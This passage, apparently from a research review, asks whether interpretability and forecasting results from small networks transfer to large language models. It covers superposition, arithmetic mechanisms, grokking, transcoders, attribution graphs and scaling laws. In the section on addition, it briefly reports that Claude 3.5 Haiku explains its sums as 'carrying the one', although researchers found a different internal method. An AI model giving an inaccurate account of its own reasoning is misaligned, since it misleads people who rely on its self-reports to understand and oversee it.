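where *I*ᵢ is the importance that the researchers assign to feature *i*.

In one experiment, the network had to compress five features into two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, it stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

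The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. Two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are each independently 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and they share a single number, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. ReLU(*h*) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−*h*) the second, unless both are active. Then they cancel and both readings are 0, so the expected squared error is 2*p*². A network that stored only the first feature and always answered 0 for the second would have an expected error of *p*. If each feature is active one time in 20, sharing gives an error of 0.005 and storing one feature gives 0.05. Sharing is worse only if *p* is above ½.

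The toy network therefore shows that superposition is possible, and it suggests that rare features favour it. Elhage and colleagues also used it to explore whether overlapping directions might make a network easier to attack, because many tiny changes to the input can add up along one direction. In the toy, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe a later test on image classifiers, in which attacks followed the pattern of overlaps more closely when the researchers made one layer narrower. Shi and colleagues still consider it unresolved how often superposition causes such vulnerability in large networks. Elhage and colleagues also expected less superposition in "mixture-of-experts" models, which run only some of their neurons on each input, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this.

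In the toy model, anyone can list the features and read their directions from *W*. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so the evidence there is less direct. Finding neurons that respond to several features is not enough to show that the features overlap, because two features can have directions that are at right angles to each other but do not line up with individual neurons, so that each neuron responds to both. Random starting values and some training methods can also put several features on one neuron when there is room for each to have its own. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these explanations contributes in a trained model.

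In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured overlaps directly in the output layer of four families of open language models. This layer has one direction for each token (a word or piece of a word), and they treated the tokens as features. The models have tens of thousands of tokens and at most several thousand dimensions, so the directions have to overlap if the layer represents every token. The lengths of the directions suggest that it does, since an ignored feature in the toy has a length close to zero. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m* as the width *m* increased, as a modified version of the toy had predicted. The part of the models' error that depends on size fell at a similar rate.

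This is good evidence for superposition in the output layer, but the 1/*m* pattern does little to show whether training arranged the directions as it does in the toy model, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*. For 50,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions, that average is 0.00025, and the smallest average possible for directions of equal length is 0.00023. A careful arrangement and a random one would therefore look almost the same on this measure.

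Liu and colleagues did not measure the middle layers, where researchers expect to find more abstract features. Confirming superposition there would require listing more features than the layer has dimensions and reading each one back accurately. Shi and colleagues found no such result for any trained network in their September 2026 survey. Superposition may also depend on the kind of network. In one time-series forecasting network, searching for additional features brought almost no benefit, and the study's author concluded that the network did not need superposition.

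Overlap may also have a different role in language models. In the simplest version of the toy model, features occur independently, and overlap results only from limited space. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) suggests that overlap between features with related meanings may itself be useful. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument and traces it to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued that such overlap lets a network generalise from one concept to related ones. If this is right, a language model might have overlapping directions even when it has enough space to avoid them, and finding overlap would not show that the model was short of space.

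The pentagons are even less likely to appear in large networks, because the shape depends on the data and the loss (the error that training minimises), and both are different in a language model. Toy networks with correlated features form clusters and rings, and changing the loss can produce one large block of overlapping features.

Researchers can also misread a toy network itself. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. Its error was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it was computing with more features than it had neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, a later team that shared a senior author with the first found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features in the target output. Without this mixing, the advantage disappeared. A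 third study then removed the mixing and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square, and the network did share neurons between computations. Details of the training set-up changed the conclusion twice, even though the network was small enough to take apart.

If superposition is common in language models, it will make them harder to explain. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) used another toy network in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* to study how overlaps between features affect the connections between them. They consider this a central issue in explaining a whole model rather than its response to one input.

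### Addition

Modular addition works like a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does modular addition. Researchers now call the network's method the Clock algorithm. For a modulus *p*, it has three steps.

1. Turn each number *a* into an angle, θₐ = 2π*ka*/*p*, where *k* is a whole number, and store the angle's cosine and sine.
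2. Add the angles, using identities such as cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b.
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

With *p* = 12 and *k* = 1, the number 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The angles add to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the angle for 2.

With a large modulus, the scores of neighbouring answers are too similar to separate reliably. If *p* is 113 and *k* is 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the numbers on either side of it score about 0.998. The network therefore uses several values of *k* and adds up the scores, and only the correct answer scores 1 for all of them.

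Even tiny networks do not all use this method. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some use what they called the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding the angles. A researcher who had analysed only one network might have concluded that training always produces the Clock.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock in three language models with six to eight billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B. Ordinary addition does not wrap round, so a circle is not enough. On a circle that repeats every 100 numbers, for example, 33 and 133 are the same point. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number *a* approximately as a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

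*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circle with *T* = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the circle with *T* = 10 gives the last digit. In the sum 37 + 48, the last digits 7 and 8 add up to 15, which is at the same point on the *T* = 10 circle as 5. The line helps distinguish 85 from 5 or 185.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a sum and replacing its internal representation of the first number with that of a different number. They then measured how much this raised the score of the answer to the new sum. Inserting the complete representation raised it by 8.34, and inserting only the nine components of the helix raised it by 7.21. Nine components from a standard statistical summary raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect.

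Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that GPT-J's middle layers bring the two numbers together and produce a helix for their sum, which its later layers turn into an answer. They could not isolate the computation that produces this helix. They suspect that it uses identities like the one in step 2, but they have not shown this. There is therefore strong evidence that the representation carried over from the small networks, but weaker evidence that the algorithm did.

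The circles may also exist for different reasons. In modular addition, the numbers wrap around in a circle. A language model learns from numbers written in base ten, which explains why its circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The small network could give researchers a reason to look for circles in a language model, but they could not have predicted those periods from it.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two versions of Llama 3, and came to a different conclusion. They say these models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3-8B responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and others respond to different patterns in the numbers. No single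 pattern identifies 158, but together the neurons give it the highest score.

About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the model's middle and later layers were enough to reproduce most of its arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule. When they disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the sums the rule applied to, and fell less on other sums. A model can still answer many sums without one of the rules because several unrelated rules apply to each sum.

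Researchers at Anthropic reported a third pattern in 2025. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the approximate size of the result while another works out that the last digit is 5, and the model combines them to get 95. (If someone asks the model how it did the sum, it describes carrying the one, as people learn to do at school.)

These accounts are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be reading the circle with *T* = 2, and a pathway for the last digit could be reading the one with *T* = 10. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with values calculated from helices, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. The studies also covered different problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly studied addition of numbers below 100, while Nikankin and colleagues studied all four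 basic operations and, in Llama 3-8B, numbers up to 1,000.

But they disagree about whether one algorithm explains how the models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods, and the helix for the sum explains less of Llama 3.1-8B's behavior than of the other two models' behavior. Models that read numbers one digit at a time, such as Gemma-2-9B, also need a way to combine the digits.

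The difference matters for predicting mistakes. A network that carries out the Clock precisely gets every sum right, but GPT-J answered only 80.5% of the sums below 100 + 100 correctly. Nikankin and colleagues found that when Llama 3-8B answered wrongly, it had no shortage of relevant rules, but the rules tended to give slightly less support to the correct answer. Someone who knew only the small network would have known to look for circles but had no reason to expect this kind of failure.

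### Delayed generalisation

Small networks often learn modular addition in two stages. They soon memorise the sums in their training data but fail on new ones. Much later, they begin to answer new sums correctly. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

Nikankin and colleagues saw no such jump when they compared versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training. The rules accumulated gradually, and the same kind of mechanism accounted for most of its correct answers throughout. However, the earliest version they analysed was already good at arithmetic, so they would have missed any earlier jump.

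In *Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026), the independent researcher Yoshiyuki Ootani tested whether three regularities of grokking in a network with 12,000 parameters also hold in networks with 1 million and 50 million. Each task was a table of 100 cells, such as the sums of two digits modulo 10. The network saw some of the cells in training and had to fill in others. Ootani counted a run as generalising if the network got at least 70% of the test cells right in two consecutive checks within 15,000 passes through the training data.

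Ootani used the same tasks and training settings at every size, except for one setting varied on purpose. Ootani also preregistered the study, fixing the predictions and success criteria before collecting the data. The main experiment had 360 runs, 12 for each condition at each size.

| Runs that generalised, out of 12 | 12,000 parameters | 1 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row withheld (ceiling 71%) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
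| Two rows withheld (ceiling 43%) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three rows withheld (ceiling 14%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict distance 4 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Conflict distance 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight decay 0.01 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Weight decay 0.1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Weight decay 0.3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If the training data contain no sum that begins with 7, a network trained from scratch cannot work out what 7 stands for in that position. Ootani withheld up to three whole rows of the table in this way and calculated the best average accuracy any method could achieve on the 30 test cells. With one row withheld, a network can work out 20 of the test cells and has to guess the other 10, with about a 14% chance of getting each right. The best possible average is therefore (20 + 10 × 0.14)/30, or about 71%.

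A single run can beat this average by luck, and one of the smallest networks met the 70% criterion when the ceiling was 43%. Ootani therefore tested whether any run's final accuracy was higher than chance could explain, and in 144 tests found none that was. As predicted, networks of every size also generalised less often, or equally rarely, when the ceiling was lower. Ootani had also expected larger networks to fall further short of the ceiling, but with one row withheld, about the same number of runs succeeded at all three sizes.

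The 144 tests without a violation give only limited support for the ceiling. In 36 of them no rows were missing, so the ceiling was 100% and no network could have exceeded it. The others could detect only large violations, because there were just 30 test cells and Ootani had to correct for the number of tests. With three rows withheld, guessing gives about four correct answers, and a run would have needed about 13 to count as a violation at the usual 5% level. The main reason to believe in the ceiling is the calculation behind it, but the tests are a useful check that no information about the missing rows leaked into training.

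In ordinary addition, the digit 3 has the same value whether it comes first or second. Ootani made tables in which some digits have different values in the two positions. The conflict distance is the smallest number of swaps that would make the two sets of values agree. It is 0 in ordinary addition. At a distance of 8, nine of the ten digits have conflicting values.

Ootani predicted that networks would take longer to generalise at greater distances. To pass the test, the rank correlation between distance and time to generalise had to be at least 0.5 at each network size. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.75 for the smallest networks, 0.85 for the middle size and 0.84 for the largest, so the prediction passed.

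However, the correlation for the largest networks cannot show that more conflict causes a longer delay. At that size, every run without conflict generalised and every run with conflict failed, whether the distance was 4 or 8. That pattern alone gives a correlation of about 0.84. It shows that conflict makes generalisation harder, but not whether a large amount has more effect than a moderate amount.

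The size of the delay did not carry over either. Without conflict, the median run began to generalise after 700 passes in the smallest networks, 900 in the middle size and 2,300 in the largest. With conflict, the larger networks did much worse. Ootani used 44 additional preregistered runs to check whether the training settings were wrong for a network of 50 million parameters. At a distance of 4, two lower learning rates (which make training adjust the parameters in smaller steps) produced one success in 24 runs, and three times as much training produced one in 12. The direction of the effect therefore held in larger networks, but predictions from the smallest network about how long a larger one would take to generalise, or whether it would generalise at all, would have been badly wrong.

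Weight decay is a training setting that shrinks a network's parameters slightly at each step. In an earlier study of networks with 12,000 parameters, Ootani found that generalisation was most likely with a moderate amount of weight decay. The new study tested this weight-decay law at rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3. For the law to hold, 0.1 had to do better than both of the other rates.

It failed at every size, including the original one, because all the runs at 0.3 generalised. Ootani attributes this to the new study starting its networks from scratch, which the earlier one did not do. The apparent law was therefore a result of one way of training. In the new data, low weight decay instead becomes more harmful as networks grow, but the runs with low weight decay may just have been too slow to generalise within 15,000 passes.

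Ootani explains the different outcomes by arguing that the ceiling and the conflict distance are properties of the task, while the effect of weight decay depends on the training procedure. This is plausible, and for the ceiling it is close to a proof. A missing row provides no information to a network of any size, as long as the training data are the only source. But a language model that had already learned addition from other texts could fill in the row and exceed the ceiling.

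The explanation is more conjectural for the delay law. The conflict distance is the same for every network, but conflict may not make learning harder for every network. A larger network could have had enough capacity to learn the two sets of values separately without much delay. Three regularities are also too few to show that properties of tasks generally carry over better than effects of training.

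In Liu's terms, Ootani made the network more complex but kept the data simple. The tables had 100 cells at every size, so Ootani could always calculate the ceiling and the conflict distance exactly. Nobody can do this for English, which has no complete table of inputs and correct answers. Ootani suggests keeping the network the same and enlarging the task until the ceiling has to be estimated, then checking whether the estimate still predicts accuracy. The networks also shared one basic design and one training algorithm, and the largest had less than a hundredth as many parameters as the language models in the studies of addition.

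## Can a simplified description of a network replace the network?

Instead of training a separate small network, researchers can simplify the large one. They compress its internal states, or describe them in terms of parts that people can label, and study the result in place of the original. This avoids the question of whether two separately trained networks learned the same mechanism, but simplifying discards information that the network may use.

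### Building a description and scoring it

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested simplified descriptions of small transformers that predict closing brackets. After "( [ ] {", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "}". The network must therefore find the most recent bracket that is still open. Transformers do this kind of search with attention. At each position in the text, the network compares a list of numbers called a query with lists called keys at that position and earlier ones, then draws most of its information from the positions whose keys fit best.

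The training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and each query and key had 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues simplified the network's second layer in three ways:

- Dimension reduction. They found the directions that captured most of the variation in queries and keys from 1,000 training strings, and discarded the others.
- Clustering. They sorted the queries and keys into groups and replaced each one with the centre of its group.
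- One-hot attention. They made the network draw on the single best-fitting position instead of a weighted mixture.

They then ran the network with the simplified part in place and counted how often it predicted the same bracket as the original.

With only four dimensions, the simplified version agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions for bracket patterns that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the network generalises. The version with one-hot attention would have led to an overestimate on strings with deeper nesting than in training, where the original got about 75% right and the simplified version did slightly better. On other strings it matched the original closely.

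The directions that vary most are not always the ones that matter on new inputs. In this network, the directions that varied most showed roughly how deep a bracket was and whether its depth was odd or even, which is often enough for a familiar string. Fitting the description to training strings also could not find any direction that the network uses only beyond depth ten. An eight-dimensional version did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original network often succeeded. Fitting the description to deeper strings might help, but the researcher would have to know in advance which new inputs to include.

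Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified networks matched the originals' predictions less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but not on Java code with deeper nesting. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention head, a unit that searches the earlier text, cut agreement on these names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

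### Interchange interventions

A description can match all of a network's outputs and still have the wrong steps. Suppose a network adds three numbers. One description is that it adds the first two and then the third, and another is that it adds the last two and then the first. Both give the right total every time.

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, can tell them apart:

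1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 7, and save the internal state that is supposed to hold the intermediate sum.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but overwrite that state with the saved one.

If the state holds the sum of the first two numbers, its value is now 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds the sum of the last two, its value is now 12, and the network should output 1 + 12 = 13. Any other output is evidence against both descriptions. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran this kind of test when they replaced number representations in GPT-J.

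Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the output the description predicts. A score of 100% means the description predicted the output correctly for every swap the researchers tried.

### The dispute over interpretability illusions

The direction that stores a feature may not line up with any single neuron, so researchers may swap only the value along that direction. Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training, adjusting the direction until the swaps have the desired effect on the output.

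Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can succeed even if the network does not normally use the direction. Their toy network turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers and then back into *x*:

(*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

The signal passes through *h*₃. *h*₁ varies but cannot affect the output, and *h*₂ is always 0 on normal runs, although changing it would change the output. If we run the network on 1 but replace its value along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ with the value from a run on 5, *h*₁ and *h*₂ each increase by 2. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network seems to store *x* along this direction, but the swap has used the variation in *h*₁ to make *h*₂ nonzero, which never happens on a normal run.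 Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model. Given a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They searched for a direction that records which name came first, looking in one MLP layer (a layer of neurons between attention steps) and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the model has no preference between the names, and above 100% it prefers the wrong one.

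| What they swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole internal state | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that later steps cannot use. (For the residual stream, the only later steps Makelov and colleagues considered were the three attention heads mainly responsible for choosing the name.) If the model uses the direction, removing the disconnected part should make little difference. That was true in the residual stream, but in the MLP layer the removal eliminated most of the direction's effect. The search could still find an effective direction after Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, so finding one in that layer is poor evidence about what the model learned.

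In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that even the *h*₃ direction in the toy network has a disconnected part, because adding (0, −1, 2) to the hidden numbers never changes the output. They calculate that without this part, swapping from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, so the one direction everyone agrees is genuine would fail the test.

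However, removing the disconnected part shortens the direction, and their calculation leaves it short. If we restore its length to 1, as Makelov and colleagues' procedure does, the output is 5 again, but the supposedly illusory direction then also gives 5. The toy network has a single output, which only one direction can affect, so both directions become the same once the disconnected part is gone. The test cannot distinguish them in the toy network, though it can in GPT-2, where the MLP layer has 768 outputs.

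Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. Swapping along the MLP direction made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream. They conclude that the search found nothing in the MLP layer, so there was no convincing explanation to mistake for a real one. They also note that a swap that lowered the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25% would score about 50% on Makelov and colleagues' measure without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, and that three with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

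The two groups agree on the measurements, and Wu and colleagues' own experiment gave similar accuracies (70% and 4%). They disagree about what makes a description wrong. Makelov and colleagues consider it wrong if the swaps work by a route that the network does not normally use. Wu and colleagues consider it wrong if the swaps fail to produce the predicted outputs, and they treat an unexpected route that works as a discovery about the network. Wu and colleagues' standard is enough for controlling the network's output. To explain how the network reaches its answers without intervention, a researcher also needs to rule out dormant routes.

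### Replacement models

More recent work tries to replace most of a language model at once. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a transcoder, a second network trained to produce the same outputs using far more units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often label these features, for example as "Michael Jordan" or "say a sport". In their "cross-layer" version, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one.

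The largest version had 10 million features, with about 88 active for each token. The resulting replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out easy prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. That study measured agreement on prompts from its own tasks, so the result doesn't show how well the replacement would do on text in general.

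Small errors in each layer can also add up. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier performed almost normally when transcoders replaced its last few layers, but worse when they replaced every layer.

To explain the response to one particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add corrections. If an MLP layer outputs 10 and the transcoder outputs 8, they add 2. They also copy the original's attention patterns instead of recalculating them. This "local replacement model" reproduces the original's output exactly, but only on that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. Another prompt needs different corrections. Because the corrections guarantee the exact match, it is not evidence that the features are right.

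Ameisen and colleagues then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the words of the prompt and the active features contribute to later features and to the answer. In the graph for the answer that Michael Jordan plays basketball, one path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another from the name to basketball. The corrections appear as "error nodes", which have no inputs, so a researcher cannot trace the computation back past them.

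Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of important nodes' input that comes from features or words. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that starts at the prompt rather than at an error node. If every node gets 90% of its input from features or words, completeness is 0.9, but a chain of five such nodes has a replacement score of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. One of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open software library for this work, reports about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on GPT-2 and a small Llama model.

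Good average scores can hide complete failures. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show why the model refused. The scores also don't measure how well the graph explains where the model attends. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed the model repeating the letter next to 1945, but not how it identified 1945 as the correct answer.

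Ameisen and colleagues also altered features in the local replacement model and made the same changes in the original. One layer later, the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so the researchers treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses to test in the original model.

### The right outputs from the wrong steps

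A replacement can reproduce every layer's output and still get the steps wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a toy network that takes four true-or-false inputs. The first layer checks whether exactly one of *a* and *b* is true, and whether exactly one of *c* and *d* is true. The second layer answers "true" if both checks succeed. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but it computed the answer directly from the inputs rather than from the results of the checks. An interchange intervention would expose the difference, because copying in the results of the checks from another run can change the network's answer but not the transcoder's.

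The cause is the penalty that keeps most features inactive during training. Activating a second feature in a later layer adds more to this penalty than letting an already active feature write to that layer too, so training tends to produce shortcuts. According to a longer account of the work on the forum LessWrong, a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while transcoders that each handled a single layer had similar numbers throughout. This fits the explanation, but nobody knows GPT-2's true steps well enough to check directly.

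Single-layer transcoders can also misrepresent how a network works. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained one to imitate a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. When one list made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature for that list, although the network treats it like any other. Olah removed the feature by also training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly.

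Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, made the same comparison in real language models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the model they studied most closely, Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP layer was only about 0.3 out of 1. Almost all of that similarity came from features that nearly duplicated a single neuron, and without them it was only 0.05. Olah expects even a good transcoder to fall short of 1, because superposition adds many small effects that are not worth modelling. But most of the features failed to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained the transcoder from a different random start. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared.

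They also built a replacement from the original neurons, keeping only the most active ones and adding a small trained correction. This replacement reproduced each layer's output less accurately than a transcoder did, but kept the model's final predictions closer to the original's. A researcher choosing between the two by reconstruction error would therefore have picked the transcoder, which changed the model's behaviour more.

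Transcoders did better at isolating specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a transcoder feature that responded most strongly to a given two-word phrase for 76% of the phrases they tested, but they found almost no neurons that did. They are unsure how far the original model represents such concepts separately, so a feature with a clear label may not correspond to a step in the model's own computation.

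## How well do small models and simple simulations forecast large systems?

Developers also use small models to forecast how large ones will turn out. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, note that the largest models cost so much that developers can train them only once. Before training, developers want to know how good the model will be and which settings and data to use. A forecast of how good it will be is a claim about a value, which is usually the hardest kind of claim to carry over from a small model to a large one. For one quantity, however, such forecasts have been very accurate.

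### Fitting a scaling law

That quantity is the loss in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Researchers average it over text the model wasn't trained on.

A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the size of the training run. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use a simple version:

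*L*(*C*) = *A*/*C*^α + *E*

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations in training (the compute), roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. *A* and α determine how large the rest of the loss is and how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

Suppose three runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute reach losses of 4.00, 3.60 and 3.28. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, 0.8 times as much. According to the formula, each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.8 times the previous reduction, so the next three reductions are 0.256, 0.205 and 0.164. The forecast for 100,000 units, a thousand times the largest run, is therefore 2.66. If noise had raised the third loss to 3.29, the forecast would have been 2.72. An error of 0.01 in one small run changes the forecast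 by more than 0.06, so researchers fit the formula to many runs if they can.

In 2024, Xiao Bi and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of their 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. König and colleagues cite this as one of many successes in predicting pretraining loss, but note that small runs alone cannot establish that a scaling law will hold at a larger size. They add that several groups, including Bi's, found that a law holds only while the mix of training data stays the same. Developers escape the extrapolator's circle by checking old forecasts against large models they have since finished, but this helps only if the next model resembles those.

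### Carrying the learning rate to a larger model

A scaling law can be misleading if the larger runs use badly chosen settings. The best learning rate usually falls as models grow, so a large network that fails at a small network's learning rate may be failing because of the rate rather than its size (Ootani tried lower rates for this reason). Developers can fit a second scaling law to the best learning rates in small runs, or they can set up the network so that the best rate stays about the same as it grows, as in the maximal update parametrisation that Greg Yang and colleagues proposed.

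To see why a special set-up is necessary, take a neuron that adds up *n* inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Suppose each input has a size of about 1. Adam, a training algorithm, initially moves every weight by about the learning rate η, in whichever direction reduces the loss. These changes all push *y* the same way, so *y* changes by about *n*η. With η = 0.001, that is 0.256 in a network 256 neurons wide and 4.096 in one 4,096 neurons wide. A single step in the wider network may be large enough to destabilise training.

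Yang's parametrisation divides the hidden layers' learning rate by the width. The wider network then gets a sixteenth of the rate, and *y* again changes by 0.256. The first layer doesn't need this correction, because its number of inputs doesn't grow with the width. If a developer lowered one learning rate for the whole network, the first layer would learn too slowly. Once each layer has the right scaling, the developer can search for the best base rate in a narrow network and reuse it in a wide one. But the argument covers only width, and longer training or different data can still change the best rate.

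### From loss to benchmark scores

Loss does not directly show what a model can do. To forecast accuracy on a test, Magnusson and colleagues add a second formula, which turns a predicted loss into a predicted accuracy:

Acc(*L*) = *a*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀))) + *b*

With a negative *k*, this is an S-shaped curve. Accuracy stays near chance while the loss is high, rises as the loss falls past *L*₀, and then levels off. If all the small models are on the first flat part, their scores give almost no information about where the rise starts.

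A test's scoring can make the rise look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a point only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time gets the full answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token, that rises to 11%, and at 95%, to 60%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such scoring explains why many abilities seem to appear suddenly. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) recounts how jumps in the arithmetic scores of GPT models disappeared when Schaeffer's group counted how many tokens were wrong instead.

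Some abilities may still be truly absent below a certain model size, and smaller models cannot be used to study them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also object that the general claim that new abilities will emerge cannot be refuted, because it does not specify which abilities or when. By contrast, the claim that loss follows a power law would be refuted if loss stopped falling at the predicted rate.

### How often a small run picks the better option

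A developer choosing between two datasets only needs to know which is better. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the dataset that does better in small models also does better in large ones. Random guessing would give 50%.

Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes and with up to three random starts for each. Models with 150 million parameters picked the better collection for a model with 1 billion parameters in about 80% of comparisons, which leaves about 60 mistakes among the 300 possible pairs. Some of these mistakes may matter little, because decision accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly, counts a mistake between two nearly equal collections as heavily as one between two very different ones. However, the larger models used only about 44 times as much compute as the small ones, and a developer planning a frontier model may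 have to extrapolate much further.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to results from models of several sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the models at one size. This is surprising because a ranking at one size ignores that models trained on one dataset may improve faster with size than models trained on another. A likely reason is that extrapolation magnifies noise, as in the example with three runs, which can outweigh the benefit of knowing the trend.

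Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that decision accuracy depends on how widely a benchmark spreads models' scores relative to how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of training. This ratio explained about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while neither the spread nor the fluctuation alone explained much of it. They improved the ratio by replacing the usual score with bits per byte, a measure of how improbable the model finds the correct answer, divided by the answer's length.

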